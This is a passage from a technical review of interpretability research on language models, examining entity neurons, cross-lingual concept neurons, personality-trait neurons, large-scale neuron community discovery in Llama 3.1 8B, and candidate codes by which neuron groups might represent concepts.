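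A group of neurons may be unnecessary if a single neuron can represent a person or place. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for such neurons and named them entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother.

They took 200 popular people, places and works from PopQA, a set of factual questions. For each name they wrote prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as a number of standard deviations $z$ from the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts, and scored the neuron by

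$$S_j = \frac{\bar z_j^{\,2}}{\mathrm{sd}(z_j)}$$

where the average and standard deviation run over the prompts about that name. A neuron with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 72, while one with an average of 8 and a standard deviation of 4 scores only 16. The rule therefore favours neurons that respond strongly and steadily whatever the prompt asks about the person. The researchers kept only the top neuron for each name. They used just two prompts per name, so some neurons may look steady by chance.

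In Qwen2.5-7B, 99 per cent of these neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. To test a neuron's effect, the researchers multiplied its activation by a factor as low as −3. This is harsher than ablation, because zeroing a neuron removes its contribution $h_j v_j$ from the residual stream, whereas a factor of −3 subtracts four times that amount. Applying this factor to the Obama neuron lowered the model's score for facts about Obama from 1 to 0.12, while its score for facts about Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 names, the intervention harmed recall of that name without damaging the model more generally.

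The injection test asks whether the neuron can supply a name that is missing from the prompt:

1. Replace the name in a question with a placeholder, as in "Who is the spouse of X?"
2. At the placeholder, set the activations in the neuron's layer to their average over many names.
3. Overwrite the Obama neuron with $m + \alpha(v - m)$, where $m$ is its average over names, $v$ is its value for Obama and $\alpha$ is a strength between 1 and 200.
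4. Check whether the first token of a correct answer is among the model's five likeliest next tokens.

The researchers had 262 questions about the 131 names and used the 109 that the model got right when the name was present. The test succeeded on 1.8 per cent of these with only the average over names, 63.3 per cent with the right neuron, and 1.8 per cent with a neuron that belonged to another name. This wrong-cell control uses the same prompt, position and kind of intervention but different content, so it rules out the possibility that any strong signal at the placeholder makes the model produce the answer.

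The test shows that one neuron can steer the model toward a name, but not that the model normally depends on that neuron alone. The researchers chose the best of nine strengths for each name, which they say may overstate the result. The higher strengths also probably push the neuron far outside its usual range.

The single highest-ranked neuron worked for 41 of 79 names, and the five highest-ranked neurons together worked for 42. Here a group adds almost nothing to its best member, so a claim that a group is the working unit should be backed by a comparison with each member alone. Groups may still matter for names that several low-scoring neurons represent in combination, which the score can miss because it ranks neurons individually. They may also matter after the neuron has identified the person, because other neurons and attention heads have to get from "Obama" to "Michelle".

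Names also often kept the same top neuron when written differently. Most misspellings of "Barack Obama" had the same top neuron as the correct spelling. "FBI" and its full form shared a top neuron, as did "Paris" in several scripts. But the words in a name can also affect which neuron is top. Among the 200 names, three pairs share a top neuron: Japan and the Empire of Japan, Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and Atlético de Madrid. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers recorded activations at the end of the name. A shared last word is not always enough, since Mexico and New Mexico have different top neurons.

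This study supports all four claims for many popular names in Qwen2.5-7B: the neuron responds to the name, affects recall, brings up facts about that name and not another, and does so on questions that differ in form from the prompts used to find it. The results are weaker in other models.

| Model | Names that passed the suppression test | Of these, names that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
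| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

These injections used the top five neurons, and in these models only 30 to 50 per cent of altered spellings, acronyms and translations mapped to the same neuron. Yona and colleagues therefore describe entity cells as model-dependent.

### How concepts come to be shared across languages

Translation keeps the concept but changes nearly all the words, so comparing languages is a good way to look for reuse. Riemenschneider and Frank (2025), in *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, followed concept neurons through the training of BLOOM, a family of multilingual models with public checkpoints. They studied the versions with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, and a smaller model they trained themselves on 16 languages.

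They chose 200 concepts, such as "house" and "earthquake", and collected English Wikipedia sentences with and without each one. They used a translation model to translate the sentences into the other languages. For each concept and language, they ranked the sentences by a neuron's highest activation in each sentence and scored the neuron by average precision. This score is calculated by going down the ranking, taking the share of sentences so far that contain the concept each time one appears, and averaging those shares. A neuron scores 1 for "earthquake" if all the sentences containing that concept rank first. The 500 highest-scoring neurons formed the group for that concept and language.

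Early in training, groups for the same concept in different languages shared few neurons. By the end, an average pair of languages in BLOOM-560M shared about 83 of the 500 neurons, or one sixth. Riemenschneider and Frank call this remarkable given more than 200 million MLP parameters, but the relevant comparison is with the model's roughly 100,000 neurons. The invented example of chance overlap had almost the same figures. There, 83 shared neurons were far more than random lists would have, but fewer than busy neurons alone could produce.

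Busy neurons are a smaller problem here than in that example, because a neuron that is equally active on all sentences gets a low average precision. But the same sentences are translated into each language, so if the English sentences about earthquakes often mention Japan, the Spanish ones will too, and a neuron for Japan could still appear on both lists. Comparing the list for "earthquake" in Spanish with the list for "house" in English would help show how much of the one sixth depends on the concept.

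The distribution of shared neurons across layers is some evidence that shared word pieces do not explain the overlap. The first layers contain many concept neurons, but languages share few of them. The shared neurons are concentrated in layers 10 to 17 of 24, where the model's activations also carry less information about the input language.

Riemenschneider and Frank also intervened on the neurons. They set each of the 500 neurons for a concept in Spanish to its median value on sentences with that concept, then generated text from BLOOM-560M without a prompt. At training step 10,000, the output was mostly in Spanish, and the text for "earthquake" mentioned tremors and volcanoes. At step 400,000, the output was mostly in English, and the example for the same concept was about earthquakes in Japan. They generated 100 texts for each of the 200 concepts and identified the language of each text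 automatically, but used examples to illustrate the topic.

The switch to English suggests that the neurons no longer determine the language, but it does not show that the model uses them when it reads or writes about earthquakes in English. English is the most common language in BLOOM's training data, so the model may favour it when the prompt is empty, and neurons from Swahili sentences never produced Swahili. The study shows that the neurons are recruited across languages and affect the text, and its examples suggest that they encode content. To establish reuse, one could choose neurons using English text, replace their activations for "earthquake" with those for "flood" in a Spanish sentence, and check whether the continuation changes accordingly.

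### Personality traits

Psychologists often describe personality by five broad traits, the Big Five, which include extraversion and agreeableness. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (Harada and Hamada, 2026) studies how language models represent these traits, mainly in Llama 3 8B Instruct. The model reads the 60 statements of a standard questionnaire, 12 for each trait, and has to name the trait that each statement measures.

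Harada and Hamada also scored neurons by average precision, using pre-nonlinearity activations at the last token. Each trait's statements were the positive examples and the other 48 were the negative ones. The top 10 per cent of neurons for any two traits overlapped far less than random lists would. The selection rule favours low overlap, which weakens this result as evidence against broad reuse. A neuron that ranks all 12 extraversion statements first can score at most 0.33 for any other trait, because the other trait's statements start at rank 13 or later. Harada and Hamada acknowledge that their procedure is designed to find neurons that distinguish the traits.

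Extraversion and agreeableness are different concepts, so a model could reuse a separate neuron group for each and still show low overlap between traits. Low overlap is therefore evidence against a single group for personality as a whole, but not against reuse of each trait's group. To test reuse, researchers would have to select extraversion neurons using the questionnaire and then try them on different material, such as a story about an outgoing character.

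A different problem is that the interventions changed a linear probe's output more than the model's own answers. For a statement about one trait, the researchers raised the neurons for a second trait to their 99th percentile and lowered those for the correct trait to their 1st. The probe, which read the trait from the residual stream, switched to the intended trait in more than 80 per cent of cases for some traits. The trait names that the model itself produced shifted by at most about 50 per cent, less consistently, and sometimes towards a third trait.

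The researchers selected neurons whose activations differ between traits, so changing them is likely to move the residual stream along directions that a probe can use. Later layers may use other directions or counteract the change, which could explain the gap. The interventions were also very large, covering 30 per cent of the neurons in a layer or in the model, which is about 4,300 per layer in Llama 3 8B. If even these interventions give limited control over the answer, a successful probe is poor evidence that the model uses the neurons in the same way. The study supports recruitment and a partial effect, but leaves content and reuse open.

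### The cases side by side

The table includes Feucht and colleagues' addition experiments for comparison.

| Case | What the inputs share | Evidence across inputs | Content-matched control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums (Feucht and colleagues) | An operation, addition | Causal: patching between tasks, in the residual stream | Yes: sources with different sums |
| Agreement (Kryvosheieva and colleagues) | Probably an operation, checking agreement | Overlap only; ablation on the same construction | None in the ablations |
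| Task domains (Han and colleagues) | A domain of related tasks | Causal: ablation across tasks | Yes: values from an input with a different answer |
| Names (Yona and colleagues) | A concept, one person, place or work | Causal: injection into new questions | Yes: a neuron for another name |
| Languages (Riemenschneider and Frank) | A concept, such as "earthquake" | Overlap, and steering from an empty prompt | Only examples for different concepts |
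| Personality (Harada and Hamada) | Nothing beyond being a trait, since each trait is a separate concept | Overlap; interventions on the questionnaire used for selection | Partial: success compared across target traits |

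## Searching millions of prompts for recurring groups

Most of the experiments described so far start from a concept or task that the researchers chose, so they cannot find groups that nobody thought to look for. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026), a preprint from Goodfire and Imperial College London, Shilov, Fel and colleagues instead ran Llama 3.1 8B on ten million prompts, looked for neurons that repeatedly mattered for the same predictions, and only then examined what each group does. They call these groups communities, after the clustering method that finds them.

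### From prompts to a network of neurons

Half of the prompts came from educational web pages, a quarter from English Wikipedia and a quarter from web pages about mathematics. The researchers added about 470,000 prompts from sources such as program code, quiz questions and text in other languages, aimed at behaviours already known to depend on few neurons.

For each prompt they scored every neuron at the last token only:

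$$a_j(x) = \left|\, h_j(x)\,\frac{\partial \log p(\hat y \mid x)}{\partial h_j(x)} \right|$$

Here $\hat y$ is the token to which the model assigns the highest probability, whether or not it is correct. The score is the absolute value of activation times gradient, so neurons that work against the prediction also count. Shilov and colleagues kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of layers 0 to 29, which gives at most 150 neurons per prompt out of about 430,000. They left out the last two layers, where the scores seemed spread over many neurons even for a single prompt.

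As a check, they tried to recover the neurons in layer 18 that Feucht and colleagues had found for arithmetic. The 40 neurons with the highest average score included 17 of the 28 addition neurons and 14 of the 15 weekday neurons. A random list of 40 would usually include none of them.

The next step links neurons that appear on the same lists more often than chance predicts. Suppose neuron $i$ appears on a share $f_i$ of the $N$ lists, neuron $j$ on a share $f_j$, and both together on $O$ lists. Shilov and colleagues describe their z-score only in words, as a measure of how unusually high $O$ is given the two frequencies. A standard version is

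$$z = \frac{O - N f_i f_j}{\sqrt{N f_i(1-f_i)\,f_j(1-f_j)}}$$

The search linked two neurons if they appeared together at least five times with a z-score of at least 8. With ten million prompts, even a weak association can pass this threshold. For example, if two neurons appear on 1 and 2 per cent of the lists and are unrelated, they will appear together about 2,000 times by chance, with a standard deviation of 44. If they instead appear together 2,400 times, an excess of 20 per cent, $z$ is about 9, which is enough for a link.

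This version of $z$ also equals $\sqrt{N}$ (about 3,162 here) times the correlation between the two neurons' appearances, so a z-score of 8 corresponds to a correlation of only 0.0025.

### Clustering at six resolutions

The links form a network with neurons as nodes and z-scores as weights. To divide it into communities, the researchers used the Leiden algorithm, which Traag, Waltman and van Eck (2018), in *From Louvain to Leiden*, designed to avoid the badly connected communities that an earlier method often produced. The algorithm looks for the division with the highest value of

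$$\mathcal{H} = \sum_c \left[e_c - \gamma \binom{n_c}{2}\right]$$

where $e_c$ is the total weight of the links inside community $c$ and $n_c$ is its number of neurons. Every pair of neurons in a community adds its own z-score and costs $\gamma$, so the average over all pairs, with unlinked pairs counted as zero, has to be at least $\gamma$. Shilov and colleagues used six values of $\gamma$, from 32 to 1,024, each double the one before. The clustering is therefore much stricter than the cut-off for a link. The table shows what each level requires of the pair in the example above, using the standard formula.

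| z-score | Correlation | Meetings needed | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (cut-off for a link) | 0.0025 | 2,352 | 1.2 |
| 32 (lowest $\gamma$) | 0.01 | 3,410 | 1.7 |
| 256 | 0.08 | 13,277 | 6.6 |
| 1,024 (highest $\gamma$) | 0.32 | 47,107 | 24 |

At the lower resolutions, a community can still reflect the mixture of texts rather than neurons working together. Suppose two neurons each appear on 4 per cent of the mathematical prompts, independently of each other, and on no other prompts. Mathematical prompts are a quarter of the total, so each neuron appears on 1 per cent of all lists, and the formula predicts that the two will appear together 1,000 times. They actually appear together 4,000 times, because both appear only on mathematical prompts, and $z$ is about 96.

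A small invented example shows why one resolution is not enough. Neuron pairs AB and BC each have a z-score of 300, and AC has 40. At a $\gamma$ of 128, all three neurons form one group, because the trio scores 640 − 3 × 128 = 256 and a single pair scores only 172. At 256, the trio scores −128, and the best division is a pair and a single neuron. At 512, each neuron is alone. The researchers pooled the communities from all six resolutions.

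The middle case also has two equally good answers, grouping A with B or B with C. Traag, Van Dooren and Nesterov (2011) introduced this way of scoring a division in *Narrow scope for resolution-limit-free community detection* and pointed out that the best division need not be unique. The Leiden algorithm processes nodes in random order, so chance can decide such ties.

After the clustering, Shilov and colleagues removed 17 neurons they call "always on", which appeared on the lists of more than 20 per cent of prompts. They kept communities of up to 128 neurons.

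### Three tests for each community

The researchers then tested the communities on about 8.9 million held-out prompts. For a prompt $x$ and a set of layers $S$, they made three interventions at the last token and measured the KL divergence from the original prediction.

| Test | Neurons set to zero in the layers $S$ | Passes if KL divergence is |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community's neurons | at least 0.7 |
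| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | at least 0.7 |

The layer test excludes cases where the layers in $S$ contribute nothing to the prediction. In those cases, the model would give the same answer with any group of neurons, so every group would count as sufficient. If the model is almost certain of one token, a KL divergence of 0.7 corresponds to halving that token's probability, and 0.2 to lowering it to about 0.82.

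Because all three tests set activations to zero, a group of nearly constant neurons like Yavuz's could pass them. The sufficiency test also keeps the always-on neurons active, so a community that passes it may depend on those neurons.

For each community, Shilov and colleagues tested one choice of $S$ for every unbroken run in the list of layers where the community has neurons. A community with neurons in layers 2, 5 and 8 gives six sets: each layer alone, 2 with 5, 5 with 8, and all three. A community with neurons in twelve layers gives 78. A prompt counts as explained if the community passes all three tests with any one of these sets. This gives each community many chances to pass, and different neurons can be responsible on different prompts. A community might pass on one prompt in layers 2 and 5 and on another in layers 12 to 14, with no neurons in common. The number of prompts that a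 community explains therefore does not quite measure how often the model reuses the same group.

### Six neurons for the word after "an"

The researchers avoided this problem in their main case study by fixing the layers and neurons. One community passed the tests on 20,339 held-out prompts, 99.7 per cent of which ended in the article "an", which must be followed by a word that begins with a vowel sound. The researchers took this community's six neurons in layers 2 to 14, one each in layers 2, 5, 8, 12, 13 and 14. They then drew 8,000 new prompts ending in "an", regardless of whether the community had passed on them. The model's most likely next word had an average probability of 0.57 on these prompts.

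| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence | Average change in the favourite word's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Zero the six neurons | 4.99 | 0.42 |
| Zero all neurons except four always-on ones | 3.15 | 0.38 |
| Keep only the six and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 | 0.08 |

Zeroing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's first choice was "essential", and without the six neurons it was "crucial". The main exceptions were set expressions such as "to give you an example", where zeroing the neurons made little difference, probably because the rest of the phrase already determines the word.

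Ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers are enough to preserve the prediction when all the others are off. Removing only the six neurons did more damage than removing all but ten, which suggests that the other neurons in these layers push the prediction towards the wrong kind of word when the six are missing.

This is strong evidence that the model uses the same six neurons in thousands of different contexts and that they affect its predictions. But all these contexts end in "an", so neurons that detect that token and raise the logits of words like "essential" would produce every number in the table. Patching could show whether the neurons encode the choice between "a" and "an". If they do, replacing their activations with those from "Diagnostic services play a" should make the model predict words like "crucial" again.

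### All 64 subsets

Shilov and colleagues measured all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts where the community had passed its tests. For each subset, they kept those neurons and the four always-on neurons and zeroed everything else in the six layers.

| Members kept | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
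| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| Layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 has the largest effect on its own, but removing either it or the layer 5 neuron from the full group makes almost no difference. Removing both raises the KL divergence by about 0.6, a positive interaction. The researchers call this redundant voting, in which the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and several combinations of them are enough to produce it.

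The pair of neurons in layers 5 and 14 preserves the prediction about as well as the whole group, so six is not a natural size for the group. Its neurons are much more redundant than those in Yavuz's groups, whose effects are nearly additive.

The community for copying from context, which has seven neurons in layers 23 to 27, works differently. In one example, the text mentions the file Delta.exe and the model later has to repeat its name. The intact model predicts "Delta" with near certainty, but without the seven neurons its top prediction is "location". Under the same procedure, keeping all seven gave an average KL divergence of 0.05. Removing a single neuron in layer 23 raised it to 7.37, so the other six cannot make up for its loss.

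Seven neurons are unlikely to represent every name the model might copy. They may instead switch on or strengthen a copying operation, while attention heads supply the name. Earlier research had identified heads that copy from context, but Shilov and colleagues did not test how the community interacts with them. Patching could also test this explanation. If the activations came from a text about a different file and the model still answered "Delta", the neurons would contribute to the copying but not carry the name.

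### How many prompts the communities cover

In 10.3 per cent of the held-out prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one set of layers. The share is lower if the same community must pass in a larger set of layers, or if communities must be smaller.

| Largest community allowed | Layers in the set | Held-out prompts covered |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | at least 1 | 10.3% |
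| 128 neurons | at least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | at least 12 | 3.3% |
| 16 neurons | at least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | at least 8 | 2.5% |

Even on a prompt it covers, a community accounts only for what the MLPs in the tested layers contribute to the prediction, because the researchers leave attention and all other layers intact. In a single layer, the tested part of a community may be just one neuron, so the four-layer figure, which is only slightly lower, is more relevant to claims about groups.

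Coverage is also uneven. At a $\gamma$ of 256, the best single resolution, all the communities together cover 5.7 per cent of prompts, and just ten of them, including the "an" community, cover about 1.5 per cent. The six resolutions together cover almost the same share of prompts as a wider set of 14, which covers 10.4 per cent.

With so many communities and layer sets, some random groups will also pass. To estimate how many, the researchers shuffled neurons within each layer among the communities that had explained at least one prompt. The shuffled groups kept their sizes and layers, and every neuron occurred as often as before. These groups went through the same search over layer sets, so the baseline accounts for the extra chances to pass that the search creates.

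The main text compares the 10.3 per cent with a random baseline of about 3 per cent, but the two figures come from experiments of different sizes. The appendix gives both figures for a run at the scale of one million prompts, evaluated on 852,263 held-out prompts. Real communities covered 9.94 per cent and shuffled ones, which are chance groupings of influential neurons, covered 2.91 per cent, so the ratio is still more than three to one. The baseline applies only to the weakest requirement, one layer or more. Shuffled groups would probably pass less often in twelve layers at once, which would make the 3.3 per cent more impressive than it looks, but confirming this would require a separate baseline.

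The held-out set for the main result includes about 416,000 prompts from the sources chosen for behaviours that need few neurons, which might have raised coverage. The smaller run left these sources out, and its coverage was almost as high.

In the same run, Shilov and colleagues compared different ways of scoring neurons in the first step.

| Score used to choose the top five neurons per layer | Coverage |
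|---|---|
| Activation times gradient (the method used) | 9.94% |
| Same, with the gradient of the margin between the top two tokens | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Shuffled communities from the first row | 2.91% |

Groups built from the most active neurons did slightly worse than random groups of neurons chosen with the gradient. This is large-scale evidence that neurons which are active together don't necessarily work together. The comparison somewhat favours the gradient, since both the gradient and the tests concern the model's next-token prediction, but the gap is probably too large to be explained by this.

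### Words, operations and concepts

To find out what the communities do, the researchers gave an OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-terra, up to 100 prompts for each of 5,281 communities from the resolution of 256. Each community had passed the tests on at least ten held-out prompts. They also gave the model the predictions with and without the community. The model assigned a label, and the researchers combined the labels into eight classes.

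| Class | Share of prompts covered | Share of communities |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 31.3% | 42.3% |
| Token suppression | 19.6% | 19.5% |
| Formatting | 19.4% | 9.3% |
| Grammar | 15.3% | 2.9% |
| Sub-word completion | 6.0% | 8.0% |
| Topic | 3.0% | 9.0% |
| Retrieval and computation | 2.9% | 3.7% |
| Other | 2.5% | 5.3% |

Common phrases and token suppression make up 62 per cent of the communities. One community promotes "each" where the text calls for "each other", but not in other uses of "each". Another, with two neurons in layer 29, suppresses the word "fraction". After "we could conceivably give", the model assigns "fractions" a probability of 0.21, which rises to 0.74 when the two neurons are turned off. The model reuses these communities in many texts, but each one handles a particular word or phrase.

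Neuron groups for operations are better examples of reuse across different wordings. A community of 42 neurons in layers 18 to 21 helps the model complete "2\*8=", find the second factor in "799 = 17 x" and convert kilometres to miles. These inputs all involve multiplication but share little wording. A separate community of eight neurons in layers 18 and 19 supports addition, in the same region where Feucht and colleagues had found their addition neurons. The search did not target arithmetic, though a quarter of the prompts came from mathematical pages.

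Two communities concern the concept of grammatical number. Nine neurons in layers 0 to 6 respond to the plural ending "-s", and without them the model continues as if the preceding word were singular. Another nine, in layers 0 to 29, help the model choose between "is" and "are" after "there". Zeroing them after "Ten cards are put into five envelopes so that there" changes the answer from "are" to "is". Testing the first group on nouns such as "children" and "mice", which are plural but don't end in "-s", could show whether it represents "plural" or only the ending.

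The topic class is closest to concepts in the ordinary sense, because its communities promote the vocabulary of subjects such as football or abstract algebra. It contains 9 per cent of the communities but only 3 per cent of the covered prompts. Even for this class, the tests show that removing the neurons changes the prediction, but they do not show that replacing football values with algebra values would change the topic.

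The 9 per cent also depends partly on the labelling rules. The labelling model was instructed to use the topic label only after ruling out nearly all the others. The class of common phrases also includes communities that promote a word because the sentence's meaning requires it, such as "dedicated" in a text about a church. Some of these may depend on meaning as much as the topic communities do. Shilov and colleagues present the taxonomy as an illustration and warn that its labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

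The method also favours words over concepts because it scores neurons only at the last token of the prompt. In Arora and colleagues' agreement sentences, that restriction would have missed most of the neurons that first encode the plural. In a prompt like "The capital of Jordan is", neurons that identify the country at "Jordan" could never enter the lists, however often the model reuses them. The method mostly captures the final stage of the computation, in which the model selects the next word. Frequency adds to this bias. A great many texts contain the article "an", but few prompts in ten million are about a given country, so the country's neurons have fewer chances to appear together in the lists. Shilov and colleagues therefore say that failing to find a community does not show that the model lacks one.

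The Leiden algorithm can also miss groups for concepts that serve several purposes, because it puts each neuron into only one community per resolution. If one set of plural neurons helped with both verbs and pronouns, the algorithm would have to put it with the verb neurons, put it with the pronoun neurons, or make it a separate community. Pooling six resolutions allows some overlap, but only where community boundaries differ between resolutions. In the three-neuron example, B belongs equally with A and with C, but no single resolution can return both pairs.

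## How a reused group could represent a concept

Shilov and colleagues found two groups of similar size that respond very differently to losing neurons. Neurons in the "an" community can mostly substitute for one another, but the copying community fails without one particular neuron. Explaining such differences requires a hypothesis about the group's code, the rule that links its activations to the value of a concept. Five codes are plausible, and each would produce a different result under intervention.

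| Code | What identifies the concept | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Voting | Each neuron detects the concept by itself | Patching any large enough subset gives the same new answer |
| Direction | One weighted sum of the activations | Changes that leave the sum constant have no effect |
| Combination | The joint pattern of neurons that each serve many concepts | Removing one neuron harms several concepts, and patching works only if every neuron that differs changes |
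| Sequence | Successive layers do different steps | Restoring a late neuron repairs the loss of an early one, but not the reverse |
| Ranges | The activation level of the same neurons | Moving the activation to another level produces another concept |

### Voting

Suppose three neurons each indicate whether a subject is plural, each is right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. If later layers follow the majority, they will be right in $0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 97.2$ per cent of cases. This gain in reliability is one reason training might produce several neurons with the same function. The real gain is probably smaller, because neurons that read the same residual stream tend to make the same errors.

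Setting one of these neurons to zero makes it always vote for singular. On plural subjects, both remaining neurons must then be right, so accuracy falls to 81 per cent. On singular subjects, the majority is wrong only if both remaining neurons are wrong, so accuracy rises to 99 per cent. Someone who tests only singular sentences would conclude that the neuron is slightly harmful. Patching gives a clearer result, since copying any two of the three activations from a singular sentence into a plural one should usually make the verb singular.

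The redundancy among the "an" neurons fits this code, but evidence from factual recall fits it only partly. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a post from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that researchers usually have to alter many neurons to stop a model from recalling a fact. Most of these neurons stand for something connected with the fact, and the post describes several paths by which models recall it. Neurons on different paths can compensate for one another without detecting the same concept. For example, one might indicate France while another raises the logit of "Paris".

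### A direction

In a direction code, no single neuron has to detect the concept. Suppose a later part of the model reads the residual stream by taking its product with a fixed vector $r$. Because neuron $j$ adds $h_j v_j$ to the stream, the group contributes

$$r \cdot \sum_{j} h_j v_j = \sum_{j} w_j h_j, \qquad w_j = r \cdot v_j$$

The reader's output depends only on this weighted sum. With weights of 1, 2 and −1 for three neurons, the activations (3, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 1) both give a sum of 3. If a positive sum means plural, both patterns indicate a plural subject equally strongly, although they share no active neurons.

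Two interventions can test this code. Changing (3, 0, 0) to (1, 1, 0) keeps the weighted sum at 3 and should have no effect on the output. Subtracting the weights from (3, 0, 0) gives (2, −2, 1), which changes the sum to −3 and should make the verb singular. Ablating single neurons is less informative because a neuron's apparent importance depends on the input. Zeroing the third neuron leaves the first pattern unchanged but raises the second pattern's sum from 3 to 4. Voting with equal weights is also a weighted sum, but each voting neuron detects the concept by itself, which none of the neurons here does.

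Chris Olah of Anthropic traces the idea of linear representation to a well-known result about word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives "queen". He also notes that features with several dimensions have made it less clear what counts as a linear representation. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* lists many such features, including circles for weekdays and months and smooth curves for the years of history.

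Representing months on a circle takes two directions. If December is at 0° and each month adds 30°, the cosine is 0.87 for both January and November. A second weighted sum, the sine, separates them, with 0.50 for January and −0.50 for November. A researcher therefore has to patch both sums together. March is at (0, 1), so copying only its cosine into a question about January gives (0, 0.50), which is inside the circle and corresponds to no month.

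### A combination code

In a combination code, the set of neurons active together identifies the concept. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a three-neuron example in which neurons 1 and 2 together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". To see what an ablation does, suppose later layers score each concept by adding the activations of its two neurons and subtracting that of the third, so the score for "cat" is $h_1 + h_2 - h_3$.

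| Input | Activations | Scores for cat, chair, bread | Scores with neuron 1 at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1 |
| Chair | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 0 | −1, 1, 1 |
| Bread | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 2 | 0, 0, 2 |

Without neuron 1, the model can't tell a cat from bread or a chair from bread, because it has lost half the pattern for cat and half the pattern for chair. The pattern for bread is unaffected. Someone who had found neuron 1 by studying cats would see an effect on chairs and might mistake it for a general-purpose neuron, or look for something that cats and chairs have in common.

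Patching distinguishes this code from voting. Changing the represented concept from cat to chair requires switching neuron 2 off and neuron 3 on. Changing only neuron 2 ties cat and chair at a score of 1, and changing only neuron 3 ties all three concepts at 1. Each concept in this example still has its own direction, with weights of 1, 1 and −1 for "cat". A combination code can therefore also be a direction code in which several concepts share the same neurons.

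The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of neurons. Three neurons form three pairs, 100 form 4,950, and the 14,336 neurons in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B form about 103 million. A model could use only a fraction of these pairs to represent concepts, because pairs that share neurons interfere when their concepts occur together.

The days of the week in GPT-2 Large partly fit a combination code, in which all seven days share a core set of neurons and each day has extra neurons of its own. Deng and colleagues' SAE components, which combine a country with a relation, are similar. But in Shafran and colleagues' test, amplifying one day's own neurons was enough to favour that day over most of the others, so the core may not be needed to tell the days apart.

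### A sequence

Members of a group can also do different steps of a computation. Suppose a neuron in layer 5 has an activation of 2 for a plural subject and −2 for a singular one. A neuron in layer 12 copies this value, a neuron in layer 20 copies it again, and the margin of "are" over "is" is twice the last activation, or 4 for a plural subject. Zeroing any one of the three neurons reduces this margin to 0, so their separate effects add up to 12, but zeroing the whole group reduces the margin by only 4.

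A researcher can find the order of the neurons by restoring them. If the neuron in layer 5 is held at zero, writing 2 into the neuron in layer 20 brings the margin back to 4. If the neuron in layer 20 is held at zero, restoring the one in layer 5 does not change the margin. Voting neurons do not show this asymmetry.

A sequence may contain only one step that represents the concept. If the layer 5 neuron represents grammatical number, changing its sign should affect a later "themselves" as well as the verb, but if the layer 20 neuron only chooses between "are" and "is", changing its sign should not affect the pronoun. Arora and colleagues' agreement neurons seem to divide this way, since those in the middle layers encode the subject's number and those in the final layers concern the form of the verb.

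Having neurons in many layers is not evidence that a group works as a sequence. The six "an" neurons are in six different layers and are still largely redundant. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Neurons in distant layers can therefore push the prediction the same way, as voting across layers requires. The copying community is a better candidate for a sequence because it fails when it loses one neuron. But a code that needs all its members at once would fail in the same way, and Shilov and colleagues did not run the restoration test that could distinguish the two.

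### Activation ranges

The same neuron might signal one concept at a low activation and another at a high one. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026), Haider, Rizwan and colleagues found that even the neurons most salient for one concept also responded to others. However, a neuron's activations for each concept formed a distinct distribution, often close to a bell curve, that overlapped little with its distributions for other concepts.

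For example, a neuron's activation might average 1 on legal text and 3 on medical text, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for both. A threshold of 2 would then classify about 98 per cent of inputs correctly. Ablating the neuron would harm both concepts, but a researcher could intervene only when the activation is above 2 and leave nearly all legal text alone. Haider and colleagues' method, NeuronLens, works this way. They report that it manipulates the target concept effectively and does substantially less damage to other concepts and to general performance than masking whole neurons.

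This does not yet show that the model itself uses the ranges. An intervention that applies only at medical levels of activation will mostly affect medical text, so it will spare legal text even if later layers ignore the distinction. The neuron also writes the same vector at both levels, only three times as long on medical text. For later layers to read 1 as "legal" and 3 as "not legal", they need a nonlinear step such as

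$$\text{legal} = \max(0, h) - 1.5\,\max(0, h - 1)$$

which is 0 at an activation of 0, 1 at 1, and 0 again at 3. Computing it takes two later neurons. A direct test would lower the activation from 3 to 1 on medical text. If the text that the model produces becomes more legal, the level matters. If it only becomes less medical, the activation probably measures how strongly a single concept is present.

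### What superposition adds

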